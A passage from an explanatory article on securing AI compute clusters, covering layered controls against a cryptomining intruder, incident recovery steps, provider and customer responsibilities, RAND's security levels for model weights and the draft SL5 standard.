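Large clusters produce so many log entries that owners often have to choose which to keep. The NIST draft gives logs from the management zone the highest priority and those from the computing zone the lowest. That makes sense for catching a takeover of the scheduler, but it may leave few details about a miner on a single node. Nodes without disks also lose their entries if the central log system fails, so the system's owner needs an alarm for that failure.

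### Adding the controls to a 100-node cluster

Suppose a company's cluster has 100 nodes with eight A100 GPUs each, and its job interface is open to the internet without a password. Every job can read and write all the shared storage and has a permanent cloud key in its settings. At early November 2026 prices, an intruder could mine about $266 worth of Ravencoin a day on these nodes.

| Control added | What the intruder can still do |
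| --- | --- |
| None | Run anything on all 100 nodes, copy or delete the data, and rent more machines with the cloud key |
| Private network | The same, if he has malware on a researcher's laptop |
| Login with a second factor | The same, if he takes over the researcher's session after she logs in |
| Separation between teams | Use her team's 10 nodes and data, and rent machines with the cloud key |
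| Hour-long, narrow credentials | Mine on 10 nodes and copy her team's data, but not delete the dataset or rent machines |
| Approved container images | The same, by downloading a miner into an approved container |
| Outgoing connections only to listed services | Upload the data to his own account at a listed service |
| Outgoing connections only to the company's accounts | Stop her team's jobs, save forged checkpoints and waste time on 10 nodes |
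| Quota on GPU-hours | The same, until her team's allowance runs out |
| Logs on a separate system | The same, but the owner can trace his jobs to her account |

The first two controls would have kept out ShadowRay's attackers, who relied on open interfaces. Separating the teams reduces the possible mining income from $266 to about $29 a day. That is slightly more than a tenth, because 100 stolen nodes would add noticeably to Ravencoin's total hash rate, reducing what each node earns. Approving images adds little here because this intruder starts from a researcher's session, but it would matter if the researcher had chosen a malicious image from a model hub.

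Even with the egress rules, the intruder can print data into a job's output and read it through the job interface, much as ShadowRay's attackers read their error messages. A limit on the size of job output makes it slow to copy a whole model this way, though a password would still fit within the limit. Signed checkpoints stored on another system would let the company undo the forgeries.

### Recovering from a break-in

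Deleting the miner rarely ends an intrusion. ShadowRay's scheduled task could bring the miner back within 15 minutes, and SANSAR's rootkit loaded from the boot image. An intruder who has copied a cloud key can still use it from anywhere after the machine is cleaned. The owner also has to make repairs in the right order to avoid destroying evidence or giving the intruder the new keys.

1. **Isolate the cluster.** The owner blocks traffic at a switch or cloud firewall, which root on a node can't normally undo. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from US and allied agencies, recommends having a way to disconnect all inbound connections during a major incident. ShadowRay's reverse shells connected outwards, so the owner has to block that direction too. The scheduler must also stop starting jobs and renting nodes.
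2. **Cancel exposed keys.** This should happen at the same time as the isolation, because a copied key still works from outside. The owner cancels active login sessions as well, but doesn't put any new keys on the infected machines.
3. **Preserve evidence.** The machines stay switched on until investigators have copied their memory, since a miner that deleted its own file may exist nowhere else. Investigators then copy the disks, job records and bills. If each node has two terabytes of memory, copying all 100 would fill 200 terabytes, so they would probably choose the head node, the first infected node and a few others.
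4. **Rebuild.** The owner reinstalls every node from a clean image stored outside the cluster, rewrites any firmware the intruder could have changed, and closes the way in. Nodes without disks load their operating system from a central server, so a restart may be enough. If the intruder altered the central image, however, every restart will reinfect them.
5. **Issue new keys and reconnect.** The rebuilt machines get replacements for every credential that the old jobs could read, including database passwords and code repository tokens. The owner restores data that matches signatures made before the break-in, then reconnects a few nodes and watches their outgoing traffic before connecting the rest.

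Rebuilding one node at a time while the cluster is still connected is risky, because an infected node can attack the clean ones. The company may have to choose between several days without a cluster and a much longer period of repeated infections.

### Provider and customer

A GPU cloud provider usually secures the building and hardware, while the customer secures its own users and data. Responsibility for everything in between depends on the service:

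| Service | Provider usually secures | Customer usually secures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole servers | Building, hardware, firmware and wiping between customers | Operating system, orchestration framework, open ports, users and data |
| Virtual machines | The above and the hypervisor | The operating system inside the VM and everything that runs on it |
| Managed cluster | The above and the orchestration framework | Users, permissions, container images, jobs and data |
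| Access to a model | The model and the machines that run it | Keys, spending limits and the data it sends |

Gaps in protection arise when a provider or customer can see a problem that the other has to fix. Lava's researchers found 672 servers on Voltage Park's network with public Node Exporter monitoring pages, according to Help Net Security. Voltage Park said that customers had set up most of these, and its security team contacted the affected customers. A provider can scan its own network for such pages, but closing them may interrupt monitoring that a customer relies on.

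The cloud providers that rented GPUs to GPUThor's researchers didn't let customers switch on error correction, so customers couldn't follow NVIDIA's advice to use it. An incident can also be hard for either side to investigate alone, because the provider holds the records of new machines and key use, while the customer holds those from inside its nodes.

The NSA advises organisations to define each party's role and consider security requirements when they write contracts. A contract for GPUs could specify how quickly the provider updates management controllers, how long it keeps account records, and who pays if a thief uses a stolen key to buy computing.

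### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, sets out the best-known scale for securing AI models. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should withstand. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
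| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication and a record of access |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, and logs of all sensitive use |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, and software that makes the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and four independent layers of security |
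| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Extreme isolation of the weights |

RAND's levels concern only the theft of weights. A company could protect its weights well and still have cryptocurrency-mining software running on a research machine that never handles them. RAND also warns that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. In 2024, RAND judged that standard products and practices couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state.

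A non-profit task force has since begun turning the top level into detailed rules. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), also covers sabotage and loss of service. Under the draft, the most sensitive models would be kept in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Enclaves would run only tested and signed code, and critical operations would need two people's approval. A physical limit on outgoing data would apply even if other defences failed.

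The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief are among the named contributors, but the draft says this doesn't imply endorsement, so the draft is weak evidence of how either company protects its own clusters. An essay by researchers who worked on RAND's report, published by the US think tank IFP, also proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

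RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapted the framework to research methods, which are harder to secure because an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation.

### Is any of the guidance binding?

None of the NIST and CISA documents described here is binding on a private AI company by itself. In May, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version of NIST's overlay, which adapts 60 general security controls to high-performance computing. Organisations outside government can choose whether to use it. NIST also sets minimum requirements for US federal systems, and CISA gives federal agencies deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers are using.

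The joint agency guidance (NSA, 2024), which is also advisory, recommends authentication for every exposed interface, isolated storage for model weights and two-person control over access to them. It is intended for owners of national security systems and defence contractors that run AI systems made by others, so it leaves most of the training process to other guidance. A customer can make any of these measures binding by writing them into its contract with the provider.

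### Costs to researchers

Strict controls slow research down. RAND expects SL4 to require much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels. Some of the everyday costs have partial answers in the NIST draft:

- Logging out inactive users can interrupt debugging or leave jobs hanging. Researchers can use tools that keep a program running after they disconnect, or the owner can require a screen lock on their computers.
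- Inspecting network traffic slows large transfers. The owner can inspect a copy of the traffic instead, but may then discover a theft only after the data has left.
- Encrypting traffic between nodes may be impractical. A private network keeps outsiders away from it, though an intruder on a node may still be able to read some of it.
- Scanning thousands of nodes for known flaws takes time. If they are identical, one may be enough. This shortcut doesn't work for finding malware, because an infected node is no longer identical to the others.

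Internal mirrors also make researchers wait for new packages. A one-day delay would have kept out October's poisoned LiteLLM release, which PyPI hosted for less than two hours. The delay could hold up an urgent fix, so the owner needs a quick way to approve security updates.

Thiergart and colleagues would let AI-run research experiments continue outside the weight enclaves, so that the strictest rules apply to fewer programs. Training one model across several sites would be harder under their design, because each enclave must stay in one building and staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. In their draft, they suggest exchanging model updates this way once a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that such training may be infeasible.
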